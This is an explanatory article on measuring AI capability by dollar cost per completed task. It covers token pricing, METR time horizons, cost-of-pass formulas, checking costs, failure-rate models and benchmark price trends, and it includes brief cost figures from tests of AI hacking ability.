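# Dollar cost per completed task as a measure of AI capability

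## What cost per completed task measures and why it is proposed

Cost per completed task measures how many dollars it takes for an AI system to finish a piece of work to an acceptable standard. The usual measure is a benchmark score, the percentage of a fixed set of test problems that a system gets right. Researchers who forecast AI progress and companies that buy AI services have begun to ask for the dollar figure as well, since a system that can do a job changes little if nobody can afford to run it.

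*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) gives an unusually complete account of what one large task cost. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, used Anthropic's Claude models in May 2026 to translate about 535,000 lines of its code into the programming language Rust. The work took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner guesses that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

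With those numbers, a reader can consider whether the job was worth the money and what a similar one might cost next year. A benchmark percentage doesn't help with either question. For example, *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for a model released in November 2026, lists results on a coding benchmark called FrontierCode 2.0. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at "Xhigh" effort, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1% at medium effort. Fable 5.2 may have scored higher because it is a better model or because it worked longer on each problem. The table doesn't include dollar costs, so a reader can't tell how much each factor contributed.

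### What goes into the bill

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are fragments of a few characters each. Running a trained model is called inference, and providers charge for it by the token. The list price is the public rate per million tokens, usually with separate rates for input (what the model reads), output (what it writes, at several times the input rate) and cached input (text the provider has already processed and stored, at a steep discount). The cached rate matters a great deal for long jobs, because a model working through hundreds of steps rereads the record of its earlier steps at every new step.

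Anthropic's *Pricing* page lists the rates for Fable 5, the model that did much of the Bun work. Applying those rates to the tokens used gives almost exactly Sumner's total. The last column shows what the same tokens would cost at the later Fable 5.2 rates.

| Kind of token | Number used | Fable 5 rate per million | Cost | Cost at Fable 5.2 rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncached input | 5.9 billion | $10 | $59,000 | $47,200 |
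| Output | 690 million | $50 | $34,500 | $27,600 |
| Cached input | 72 billion | $1 | $72,000 | $14,400 |
| Total | | | $165,500 | $89,200 |

The largest item on the Bun bill was cached text, which the models had already read. In September 2026 Anthropic cut the rate for cached text by 75% and left the base rates unchanged, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). That cut would have reduced the Bun bill by $54,000. By November the tokens on that bill cost a little over half of what they had in the summer.

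However, a different model would have used more or fewer tokens for the same job, and the difference can outweigh a price cut. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud bills, cites independent tests in which Fable 5.2 at maximum effort cost roughly twice as much per task as its predecessor, despite charging less per token.

List price can also differ from what the user pays. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) points out that Anthropic employees don't pay for their tokens. Large customers may get discounts. The provider's cost of running its chips is a third number, which outsiders mostly have to guess.

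The models in the Bun project worked as agents. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as the ability to edit files and run programs, so it can carry out many steps by itself. The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and memory and manages the loop. Sumner's scaffold ran about 64 copies of Claude at once at its peak, and for each copy that wrote code, at least two others checked the code for faults, which added to the cost. The same model in a simpler scaffold would have used fewer tokens per line of code and probably let more bugs through, so cost per task always measures a model and its scaffold together.

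The cost per completed task also depends on when the task counts as completed and which expenses are included. Sumner merged the new code once Bun's entire test suite passed on every platform, with no tests skipped or deleted. This is a demanding standard, since few software projects have a suite with a million checks. The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions (things that had worked before and now didn't), which the team has since fixed. The $165,000 covers only the tokens used before the merge. It excludes the later repairs and security reviews, as well as Sumner's time, most of 11 days of watching the agents and correcting their instructions.

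Most published figures rest on automatic tests, which can be more lenient than a person would be. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents' performance drops substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. A lower success rate raises the cost per completed task.

### The time horizon

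METR is also the source of the measure that cost per task most often accompanies, the 50% time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on most of a set of 170 tasks, nearly all in software, that ranged from one second to 30 hours of human work. They then had each model attempt each task about eight times and fitted a curve to the results:

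$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big((\log h - \log t)\cdot \beta\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time a person typically needs for the task, $\beta$ sets how steeply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When $t$ equals $h$, the expression in brackets is zero and the probability is one half, so $h$ is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time. OpenAI's o3 model had a horizon of about 110 minutes in the 2025 paper. The horizon measures how hard a task an agent can handle, though people often misread it as the length of time the agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

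### Three questions about cost

Someone who asks whether AI is getting cheaper may have any of three things in mind:

- What does it cost to get the same task done, or reach the same score, as models change? This is the fixed-task cost.
- What does it cost to run the best available model on the hardest tasks it can do? This is the frontier cost.
- What does the AI cost as a fraction of paying a person for the same task? This is the cost ratio.

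The answers can move in different directions at once. Suppose a programmer costs $100 an hour, and the best model in some year can just about manage a two-hour bug fix, at $10 per success. A year later a new model does the same fix for $2. It can also build a feature that would take the programmer 20 hours, and for that it needs $100 worth of tokens. (All of these numbers are invented.)

| | First year | Second year |
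|---|---|---|
| Cost of the two-hour bug fix | $10 | $2 |
| Hardest task the best model can do | Two-hour bug fix | 20-hour feature |
| AI cost of that hardest task | $10 | $100 |
| Programmer's cost for that hardest task | $200 | $2,000 |
| Cost ratio on that hardest task | 5% | 5% |

The cost of the fixed task has fallen by 80%, while the cost of tasks at the frontier of what the models can do has risen tenfold. A model still costs only 5% as much as a person on frontier tasks, and on the old bug fix the ratio has dropped to 1%, so a cost ratio means little without knowing which task it refers to.

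*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organization Redwood Research, separates two reasons that spending per task can rise. Models may take on larger tasks, which would also cost more to give to a person, or they may use more compute relative to the human cost of a given task. Only the second reduces their cost advantage over human labor. If the 20-hour feature had cost $1,000, the ratio of AI cost to human cost would have risen from 5% to 50%, and another tenfold increase would have made the programmer cheaper. An analyst who saw only the invoices in this example might mistake the first kind of increase for the second and conclude that progress depended on spending that would soon hit a limit. Redwood Research illustrated the argument with made-up curves and said only that it suspects most progress in 2025 was of the first kind. Testing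 this would require data on both token use and human time for the same tasks.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling fast, but that much of the progress in top scores came from using more expensive models. It concludes that scores reported without prices may give a "warped picture" of progress in what a dollar buys.

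### The case for counting dollars

A system's score depends on the budget the tester gives it, and most reports of scores leave that budget out. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model the institute tested could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who had stopped at 10 million would have recorded a failure and might have attributed it to lack of skill.

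Many benchmarks probably end runs too early. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, each task would take a person a few hours and so cost hundreds of dollars in labor, while agents spend at most a few dollars per run, according to joelbkr's *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the ICML machine-learning conference, Noam Brown proposed replacing single scores with curves of performance against compute. Cost per completed task is less informative than a full curve, but it identifies one point on that curve, the spending at which the work gets done.

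Percentage scores also barely distinguish between models that get nearly every question right, even though those models can differ tenfold in price. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes how, by May 2026, the leading models had saturated GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and many other classic tests. The time horizon has a similar limit for now. METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

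Dollars also provide a common unit for different resources. A person's effort is measured in hours and an agent's in tokens, and AI research uses processor time for experiments as well. METR (2026) chose dollars over hours for this reason in a July 2026 post that compares people and agents on equal budgets, and observed that the time horizon method doesn't fully specify what either may spend. Dollars can also measure mixed work, where a programmer does part of a job and an agent does the rest, because wages and token costs can be added together.

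A cost figure can't replace scores altogether. In a companion catalogue of capability metrics, METR (2026) notes that the spending needed to reach a fixed score is finite only if the model can reach that score. A task beyond a model's abilities has no price, and some of the most important progress occurs when such a task becomes possible at a high price. METR also notes that a cost ratio stays meaningful after agents beat people at every budget, while several other comparisons with people do not.

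Companies care about cost per task because they have to choose what to buy. To help them choose, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, asks firms in *A scorecard for the AI age* (July 2026) to track how much useful work the AI completes, what each successful task costs, how dependable the results are, and whether each dollar buys more as usage grows. To calculate the cost per successful task, a firm picks one workflow and defines what "done" means, such as a resolved customer complaint or a code change that passes its tests. It then divides the full cost of the work, including retries, human review and rework, by the number of tasks that met the standard. A model with a lower price per token can cost more by this measure. For example, a model that costs $1 an attempt and succeeds one time in five costs $5 per success, while one that costs $3 an attempt and nearly always succeeds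 costs little more than $3 per success.

Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* observes that OpenAI's models are among the most expensive on the market, so the company gains if customers look at outcomes instead of list prices. The scorecard's main example is a coding benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 72.7% against 69.9% for Claude Fable 5, at an estimated 36% lower cost. That estimate covers only the charge for using the models and leaves out the staff time and review that Friar tells customers to count. Executives also told Axios that they increasingly send everyday tasks to the cheapest model that can do them and keep the top models for the hardest work. They seem to be applying the same calculation and reaching a result less favorable to OpenAI, which suggests that the formula itself doesn't favor expensive models. Whether an expensive model costs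 less per completed task depends on the task and on how honestly a firm counts failures and checking.

The main worry about the measure is that prices, wages and the definition of success can all change while AI systems' capabilities stay the same. A fall in cost per task is good evidence of progress only if whoever reports it has held those three factors constant or corrected for them.

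## How the cost of a success is calculated

The simplest way to price a success is to divide what one attempt costs by the chance that it works. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, named the result after their title:

$$v = \frac{C}{R}$$

Here $C$ is the average cost of one attempt at a problem and $R$ is the probability that an attempt gives a correct answer. The formula describes someone who keeps trying until an attempt succeeds. The first attempt always happens. A second happens only if the first fails, which has probability $1-R$, and a third only if both fail, which has probability $(1-R)^2$. The expected number of attempts is therefore

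$$1 + (1-R) + (1-R)^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{R}$$

and each attempt costs $C$.

Suppose model A costs $2 an attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, while model B costs $0.50 and succeeds 5% of the time. Model A needs 2.5 attempts on average, so a success costs $5. Model B needs 20, so a success costs $10, even though each attempt costs a quarter as much. These are averages, and the cost of a single task can be much higher or lower. About one user of model B in 20 would still not have a success after 58 attempts, having spent $29.

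A problem that the model never solves has $R = 0$ and so an infinite cost, and a single one makes the average over a whole benchmark infinite too. Erol and colleagues get around this with the frontier cost-of-pass, which takes the cheapest option for each problem from all the available models and a human expert:

$$v_{\text{frontier}} = \min\left(\min_m \frac{C_m}{R_m},\ \text{expert's fee}\right)$$

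An expert's fee is estimated from the time a problem takes and the going rate of pay, assuming that a qualified expert nearly always gets the answer right. Because an expert is always available, the average cost stays finite, and it was used to track how fast the cost of benchmark answers was falling.

The expert's fee can make up most of the cost of a success. With only OpenAI's o1 model and an expert to choose from, the average GPQA question cost $8.07. When Erol and colleagues repeated the calculation with Indian rates of pay for the expert, the average fell to $4.24. The price of using o1 was the same in both calculations, so the difference came from the expert's fee for the questions that o1 never got right.

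### Paying for the check

Someone also has to find out whether each attempt worked. If that costs money, it belongs in the numerator, because the user pays for it on failed attempts as well:

$$v = \frac{C + C_{\text{check}}}{R}$$

The table adds a $20 check, perhaps ten minutes of a specialist's time, to each attempt by the two models above.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt | $2 | $0.50 |
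| Chance of success | 40% | 5% |
| Cost per success, no checking cost | $5 | $10 |
| Cost per success, $20 check per attempt | $55 | $410 |

With checking included, model B goes from twice as expensive as model A to more than seven times as expensive, because a person has to look at 20 attempts to find one good one. Checking makes up $400 of model B's $410 cost per success, so making its tokens free would save only $10. A cheap, unreliable model is therefore a good buy mainly where a computer can do the checking.

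### Rare successes can be affordable

When checks and retries cost almost nothing, even a very low success rate can be enough. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* gives two examples from the firm's tests of AI models' hacking ability, both with a cost per success that many criminals could afford. In one test, the model had to exploit a misused cryptographic scheme. It succeeded in only 1.7% of runs, but each run cost $3.81, so a success cost about $224. In the other, it had to move through a network and exploit a known software flaw. It succeeded in 4.16% of runs at $40.18 each, or $965 per success.

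The successful runs were cheap, averaging $2.87 in the first test and $7.15 in the second, because the model stops when it reaches its goal and otherwise continues to the limit the tester set. Using $7.15 as the price of the second attack would understate it by a factor of 135. The limit also affects the cost per success. For example, if no successful run in the second test cost more than $15, stopping every run at $15 would have kept all the successes and reduced the cost of each to at most $361.

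A test with no successes can only give a lower bound on the cost of a success. Irregular wants testers to report how much they spent before they gave up, and a statistical rule of thumb shows why. If all $n$ runs fail, the true success rate is probably below $3/n$ (with 95% confidence), so a success probably costs more than a third of the money spent. That lower bound is about $3,300 after $10,000 of failed runs, but only 67 cents after $2 of failed runs, which rules out almost nothing.

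### When the assumptions fail

Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate gives the correct cost per success only if attempts are independent, the user can recognize a failure, and failures do no harm beyond the money spent on them.

Attempts are often not independent when a success rate covers many tasks. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites Nguyen and Fithian's finding that, in METR's data, a model's attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if they had been independent. Much of a model's average therefore comes from tasks it nearly always completes and tasks it almost never does. Suppose model A's 40% success rate is the average of 75% on half of its tasks and 5% on the other half. A success costs $2.67 on the easy tasks and $40 on the hard ones, or about $21 on average, but applying the formula to the pooled rate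 still gives $5. At a fixed price per attempt, any error from pooling is an underestimate of the average cost.

Erol and colleagues remove most of this error by calculating the cost separately for each problem. Runs can still depend on each other, for instance if a server fault spoils a whole batch. If an agent keeps notes on what went wrong, it may do better on its next try, and the formula then overstates the cost.

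If the user can't recognize failures, retrying doesn't help, because the user doesn't know when to stop. Erol and colleagues demonstrated this by telling a small model to answer multiple-choice questions at random. Its frontier cost-of-pass on GPQA was $0.00021, against $8.07 for the best model answering normally. Random guesses are right a quarter of the time on every question, so the calculation never includes the cost of an expert, even though the guesses are useless to anyone who doesn't already have the answers.

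Most real checks are somewhere in between and let some errors through. Suppose the $20 check passes every correct result and also 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts by model B, 50 are correct and pass, and so do 95 of the 950 wrong ones. The cost per accepted result drops from $410 to $141, which looks like an improvement, but two thirds of the accepted results are wrong. For model A the share is 13%. In general, if the check passes a correct result with probability $g$ and a wrong one with probability $f$, the wrong share of accepted results is

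$$\frac{(1-R)f}{Rg + (1-R)f}$$

This is a simple case of a law derived in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026; a different Zhao). A second check can help if its mistakes are independent of the first check's. Applying such a check to the 145 results that passed would cut model B's share of wrong results to 16%, at a cost of $393 per accepted result.

Retrying can't make up for a check that accepts wrong answers. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write short programs, accepted those that passed a benchmark's ordinary tests, and then checked them with a much longer set of hidden tests. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. Even with an unlimited budget, some of them couldn't have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model. When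 Stroebl and colleagues also counted a penalty for each wrong program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even if computing was free. Problems that take many attempts tend to be hard, so a pass on a late attempt is more likely to be false. The models in that study are now old, but the argument applies to any check that lets errors through. It doesn't apply to mathematical proofs in a language that a computer can verify, where retrying is safe.

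Failures can also do damage. If each failure causes a loss $L$, the user suffers $(1-R)/R$ failures per success on average, and the formula becomes

$$v = \frac{C + C_{\text{check}} + (1-R)L}{R}$$

If each failure costs $10, perhaps to calm an annoyed customer, a success costs $15 more with model A and $190 more with model B. Sometimes a failure can also prevent further attempts, which makes the success rate more informative than the cost. Irregular points out that a failed attack on a well-guarded target can alert the defenders and permanently close off that route. If each failure had a 10% chance of doing so, an attacker with the 1.7% success rate above would have only about a 15% chance of ever succeeding, however much money was available.

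### How cost grows with the length of a task

Longer tasks cost more to attempt and also fail more often. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for the second effect: an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. METR's 50% time horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive element. An agent gets through one horizon's worth of work half the time, two horizons' worth a quarter of the time, and so on. For a task of $t$ hours and a horizon of $h$ hours,

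$$R = 2^{-t/h}$$

Ord reasoned that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and that failing any of them means failing the whole task. He found that this curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own, with one fewer parameter. It predicts that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is about a third of the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, METR had measured about a quarter (15 minutes against 59).

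Now suppose an attempt costs $c$ for each hour of human work in the task, and a person costs $w$ an hour. An attempt costs $ct$ and the agent needs $2^{t/h}$ of them on average, so

$$\text{agent's cost per success} = c\,t\,2^{t/h}, \qquad \text{person's cost} = w\,t$$

The two are equal when $2^{t/h} = w/c$, which gives a break-even length of

$$t = h \log_2 \frac{w}{c}$$

If the agent costs 1/32 as much per hour of work, the break-even length is five horizons. The table uses invented prices of $5 and $160 an hour and a horizon of 10 hours.

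| Length of task | Chance of success | Agent's cost per success | Person's cost | Agent's cost as a share of person's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 50% | $100 | $1,600 | 6% |
| 20 hours | 25% | $400 | $3,200 | 13% |
| 30 hours | 12.5% | $1,200 | $4,800 | 25% |
| 50 hours | 3.1% | $8,000 | $8,000 | 100% |
| 60 hours | 1.6% | $19,200 | $9,600 | 200% |

The agent is far cheaper than the person on short tasks, but this advantage disappears quickly as tasks get longer. Halving token prices adds only one horizon to the break-even task length, while doubling the horizon at the same hourly price doubles that length. This simple version also assumes that the person always succeeds, which understates the human cost per success. In METR's data, human success rates also fell with task length.

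Checking shortens the range a good deal. If a person needs 10% as long to check an attempt as to do the task, the break-even length drops from five horizons to 2.9, and even free tokens would raise it only to 3.3. (The 10% is an assumption, and real review costs vary with the kind of work.)

### Does the failure rate really stay constant?

Ord changed his mind within a year. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that added one parameter, $k$, to let the failure rate change during a task:

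$$R = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

With $k = 1$ the failure rate is constant, and with $k$ below 1 it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. This means agents succeed more often than the half-life rule predicts on tasks longer than their horizon, and less often on shorter ones. METR's curve, which declines even more slowly on very long tasks, fits slightly better than Hamilton's.

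The break-even length depends heavily on the choice of curve. The next table keeps the agent's hourly price at 1/32 of the person's. For METR's curve, it uses a slope of 1, close to Zhao's estimates for some leading models.

| Curve | Success at five horizons | Break-even, tokens only | Break-even with 10% checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate | 3% | 5 horizons | 2.9 horizons |
| Falling failure rate, k = 0.6 | 16% | 15 horizons | 6.0 horizons |
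| METR's curve, slope 1 | 17% | 31 horizons | 6.6 horizons |

Without checking, the agent breaks even at a success rate of just 1 in 32, or about 3%. The curves differ most for very long tasks, where there is little data to choose between them. A 10% check raises the break-even success rate to about 13%, where the two slower curves are close together.

However, these curves may not describe what happens within a task. Suppose every task has a constant failure rate, but the rate is higher for some tasks than for others. The agent's successes on long tasks then come mostly from the easier ones, so the average success rate falls more slowly than it would for any single kind of task. On a graph, this looks the same as an agent that becomes less likely to fail as it works. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Zhao proves that falling, constant and rising failure rates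 can all produce the same curve when its slope is below 1.

Zhao looked at how often two runs of the same task both succeed and found no clear sign of a falling failure rate for any model in METR's data. For the five leading models in the older of two data sets, the results suggested a rising rate. This evidence is weaker than it seems because it assumes, among other things, that a long task behaves like a short one that keeps going, which can't be tested with METR's data. In the newer data set, the sign of a rising rate disappeared when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

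The difference matters to a buyer deciding whether to retry a failed task. Retrying long tasks is generally worthwhile if failure rates fall during a task, but if tasks simply differ in difficulty, it works for some and wastes money on the rest. A cautious buyer can try the agent once and give the task to a person if the agent fails. This saves money whenever the agent's chance of success is higher than the combined cost of an attempt and its check, divided by the cost of having the person do the task. The break-even lengths are the same as in the table, and the buyer doesn't have to assume that attempts are independent.

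### Splitting the work into checked steps

The exponential growth in cost comes from throwing away the whole attempt after any mistake. If someone can check the work along the way, the agent only has to go back to the last point that passed. Zhao and colleagues work out the cost of a job with $n$ steps, where each step goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, the agent checks its work every $k$ steps (a different $k$ from Hamilton's), and a check costs $c_v$ times as much as a step:

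$$T(k) = \frac{n}{k}\,(k + c_v)\,(1-\varepsilon)^{-k}$$

If an agent has a 5% error rate per step and a check costs as much as a step, a 100-step job costs as much as about 17,000 steps when checked only at the end, and about 153 when checked every four steps. With a fixed gap between checks, the total cost grows in proportion to the length of the job. The best gap is roughly $\sqrt{c_v/\varepsilon}$ steps, where $c_v$ is the cost of a check relative to a step and $\varepsilon$ is the error rate per step, so the gap should be longer for expensive checks and shorter for error-prone agents.

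Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 calculations on very large numbers. The model made an error in about 5% of steps and, without checks, got 51 of 100 chains right. With a check every four steps, it got 99 of 100 right at a cost equal to 25.2 steps, exactly as they had forecast. Checking only at the end would have cost about 38 steps, according to the formula. But checking was easy in this setup because ordinary software combined each segment's arithmetic into a single formula at no charge.

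Where no such check exists, agents can vote. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used a small, cheap model to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with 20 disks and just over a million moves. A fresh copy of the model proposed each move, more copies voted until one answer was three votes ahead, and the system finished without a mistake. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of this method grows as $s \ln s$ for $s$ steps, only slightly faster than the number of steps, but grows exponentially with the number of steps given to each copy.

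The puzzle suits the method unusually well because the prompt contained the strategy, every move was a separate small question, and different copies rarely made the same mistake. Software projects with good tests for each part can come fairly close to this. But someone still has to decide what the parts are, and a mistake in that plan can pass every test of the parts. The constant-failure formula is therefore best read as the cost of work that nobody can check until the end.

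### From one number to a spending curve

All these formulas take the cost of an attempt as given, but that cost depends on how long the user lets the agent work. A spending curve shows the results at each budget. METR's July 2026 catalogue of metrics starts from two such curves for the same task, one for an agent and one for a person, and defines each metric as a way of reading the two curves. Here are two invented curves.

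| Spending | Agent's score | Person's score |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 40 | 0 |
| $100 | 60 | 20 |
| $1,000 | 70 | 60 |
| $10,000 | 75 | 90 |

Most benchmarks report the score at a fixed level of spending, while studies of falling prices use the spending needed to reach a fixed score. For example, an agent might score 60 points with $100 and 70 with $1,000, while a person scores 20 and 60 with the same budgets. The returns to spending are the points gained by spending more, here 10 for the agent and 40 for the person. Human-relative cost is the person's cost divided by the agent's cost at the same score. At 60 points, it is $1,000 divided by $100, or 10. The cost ratio is the inverse, 10%. METR also defines a human-relative saving, the most money that using the agent can save (here at least $900), and an expenditure horizon, the budget at which the person's score matches the agent's.

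One number is enough if the curves of score against spending have certain shapes. When an agent's score stops rising after modest spending, METR considers the raw score at a reasonable budget sufficient. If each new model did everything its predecessor did at, say, a third of the cost, the cost of reaching any fixed score would capture all the progress. METR doubts that this is typical, because new models often make their largest gains at high spending and reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. Human-relative cost is the same at every score only if the agent's curve has the same shape as the person's and differs by a constant factor in cost. The invented example doesn't meet this condition, because the agent is 10 times cheaper than the person at 60 points but has no known cost at 90.

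Once agents beat people at every budget, human-relative cost is the only comparison with people that METR expects to remain useful. The expenditure horizon no longer exists, because the person doesn't catch up at any budget. The time horizon also loses its meaning, because it depends on finding tasks long enough for the agent to fall behind. The human-relative saving may keep growing with the size of the job, though calculating human-relative cost still requires a score that people can reach. Measures that use only the agent's curve are unaffected.

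## What benchmark records show about prices over time

The longest records of what AI work costs come from benchmarks, because testers have given the same questions to successive models for years. To find a price trend, an analyst picks a score and finds the cheapest model that reached it at each date. This gives a fixed-task cost, where the task is answering the same questions about equally well.

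Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on six benchmarks. One series starts with OpenAI's GPT-4, which scored about 33% on the hardest set of GPQA science questions, and adds each later model that scored at least as well at a lower price. Prices are per million tokens, averaged over three input tokens for every output token.

| Date | Model | Price | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
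| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $37.50 | 33% |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | $15.00 | 50% |
| February 2024 | Mistral Large | $6.00 | 36% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 | 33% |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 | 39% |
| December 2024 | Phi 4 | $0.12 | 53% |

Epoch AI's exponential fit to these prices falls 40-fold a year, while the first and last prices alone give a 27-fold annual drop. Most of the drop came between November 2023 and May 2024. The price then hardly moved for seven months, although Phi 4 scored 14 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash, an improvement that a price series for a fixed score does not measure.

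The score in this example is also very low. Random guessing scores 25% on GPQA, so if GPT-4 guessed on every question it couldn't solve, it could solve only about 11% of the questions.

Across all the benchmarks and scores that Epoch AI tried, prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The steepest trend, for GPT-4o's score on GPQA, is based on four models from a seven-month period in which the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12. The 900-fold figure is an extrapolation that assumes prices would have kept falling at the same pace for another five months.

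Price cuts for models of the same class explain only a small part of these trends. Du (2026) found in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, so both fall less than 2-fold per year. Most of the rest comes from cheap models becoming good enough to replace expensive ones.

### From token prices to the price of a benchmark run

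A price per token leaves out how many tokens a model needs. Gundlach and colleagues therefore multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price that any provider charged for them at the time. Their prices cover April 2024 to November 2025 and come from archived web pages of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. They fitted this equation to the data:

$$\log(\text{price}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \ln\frac{s}{1-s} + \beta_2 t$$

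Here $s$ is the share of questions a model gets right and $t$ is the date, so $\beta_2$ measures how fast the price changes for models with the same score. The middle term gives more weight to score changes near 0% and 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts nearly four times as much as a rise from 50% to 55%.

The main results leave out any model that an earlier model beat on both score and price, since a buyer who cares only about those two things would never choose it. AIME here is a set of practice problems for an American mathematics competition, and SWE-bench Verified is a set of real bugs in software projects for models to fix.

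| Benchmark | Yearly fall in price at a fixed score | 90% confidence interval | Yearly fall with all models included |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 | 3.8-fold |
| AIME | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 | 7.0-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 | 1.6-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues summarize the trend as prices falling 5- to 10-fold a year. The evidence is much weaker for software than for question answering. The SWE-bench estimate uses only 13 data points, and its interval is too wide to rule out a rise in prices. That is unfortunate because fixing bugs is the closest of the three tasks to the work that companies pay agents to do.

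### Competition, chips and algorithms

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much different causes contributed to the fall in prices. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so many companies sell access to the same one, and none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. The researchers therefore treated the fall in open-model prices as technical progress and any additional fall among models in general as an effect of competition. From the technical progress, they divided out the improvement in chips, whose cost for the same performance drops by about 30% a year, and attributed what remained to algorithms. The yearly factors for competition, chips and algorithms multiply to give the total fall in price.

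| Source of the fall | GPQA | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Hardware | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Algorithms | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Total | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The algorithmic share of about 3-fold a year is a remainder, so it includes anything that lets a model reach the same score with less computing, such as better training data or small models that learn to imitate large ones. It is also uncertain, with an interval of 1.5 to 6.8 on GPQA. The GPQA figure drops to 0.85, or no progress, when the calculation includes every open model, even those an earlier model had already beaten on score and price. The competition factor may also reflect other causes. On AIME, closed models may have become cheaper for a given score because their makers improved faster at mathematics, rather than because profit margins shrank.

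### Why the estimates disagree

A 50-fold median and a 5- to 10-fold average would lead to very different forecasts. Gundlach and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap: they counted the extra tokens that recent models use, they included many more models, and the earlier data may have come from an unusually fast period when the technology was new.

Epoch AI's checks weaken two of these explanations. It excluded reasoning models, which write long chains of intermediate work before they answer, and compared six price trends with and without token counts. In the trend that differed most, the two rates were 200-fold and 400-fold a year. Prices also fell more slowly in the early years. The fastest trends began after January 2024, and excluding earlier data raised the median to 200-fold a year.

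The choice of scores probably matters more. Each of Epoch AI's series begins when a new model has just set a record, which is usually when that level of performance is most expensive. Gundlach and colleagues estimate one average rate for all scores on a benchmark. When they split GPQA by score, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest group and 1.7-fold for the lowest. The price of a new ability should therefore fall faster than the average, at least at first.

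The kind of task matters as well. Erol and colleagues tracked their frontier cost-of-pass, which takes the cheapest model or human expert for each problem, from May 2024 to February 2025. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it halved every 2.6 months, or about 25-fold a year. On AIME problems from 2024 it halved every 7.1 months, or about 3-fold a year. For simple arithmetic, school word problems and knowledge questions, the cost dropped sharply with the first few models and then leveled off. (The halving times apply only to the part of the cost above a fitted floor.)

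Reasoning models accounted for most of the reduction in the cost of a correct answer in mathematics, even though they cost more per token. Erol and colleagues' figures imply that a correct AIME answer would have cost about five times as much without these models. They made no difference to the cost of two-digit addition, because small models already got nearly every problem right.

### ARC-AGI, a benchmark that publishes its costs

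Most benchmark operators publish only scores, so researchers have to reconstruct the prices. However, ARC Prize, the organization that runs ARC-AGI, also records costs. ARC-AGI is a series of visual puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the first version in a cheaper mode and 87.5% in a more expensive one, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*.

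Even for o3 on ARC-AGI, the starting price is uncertain. Willison, in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted that the cheaper mode cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each. He also noted that the expensive mode used roughly 172 times as much computing, which would put it at about $2,900 a puzzle. A later paper from the benchmark's makers, *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), estimated the two modes at $200 and $20,000 a puzzle.

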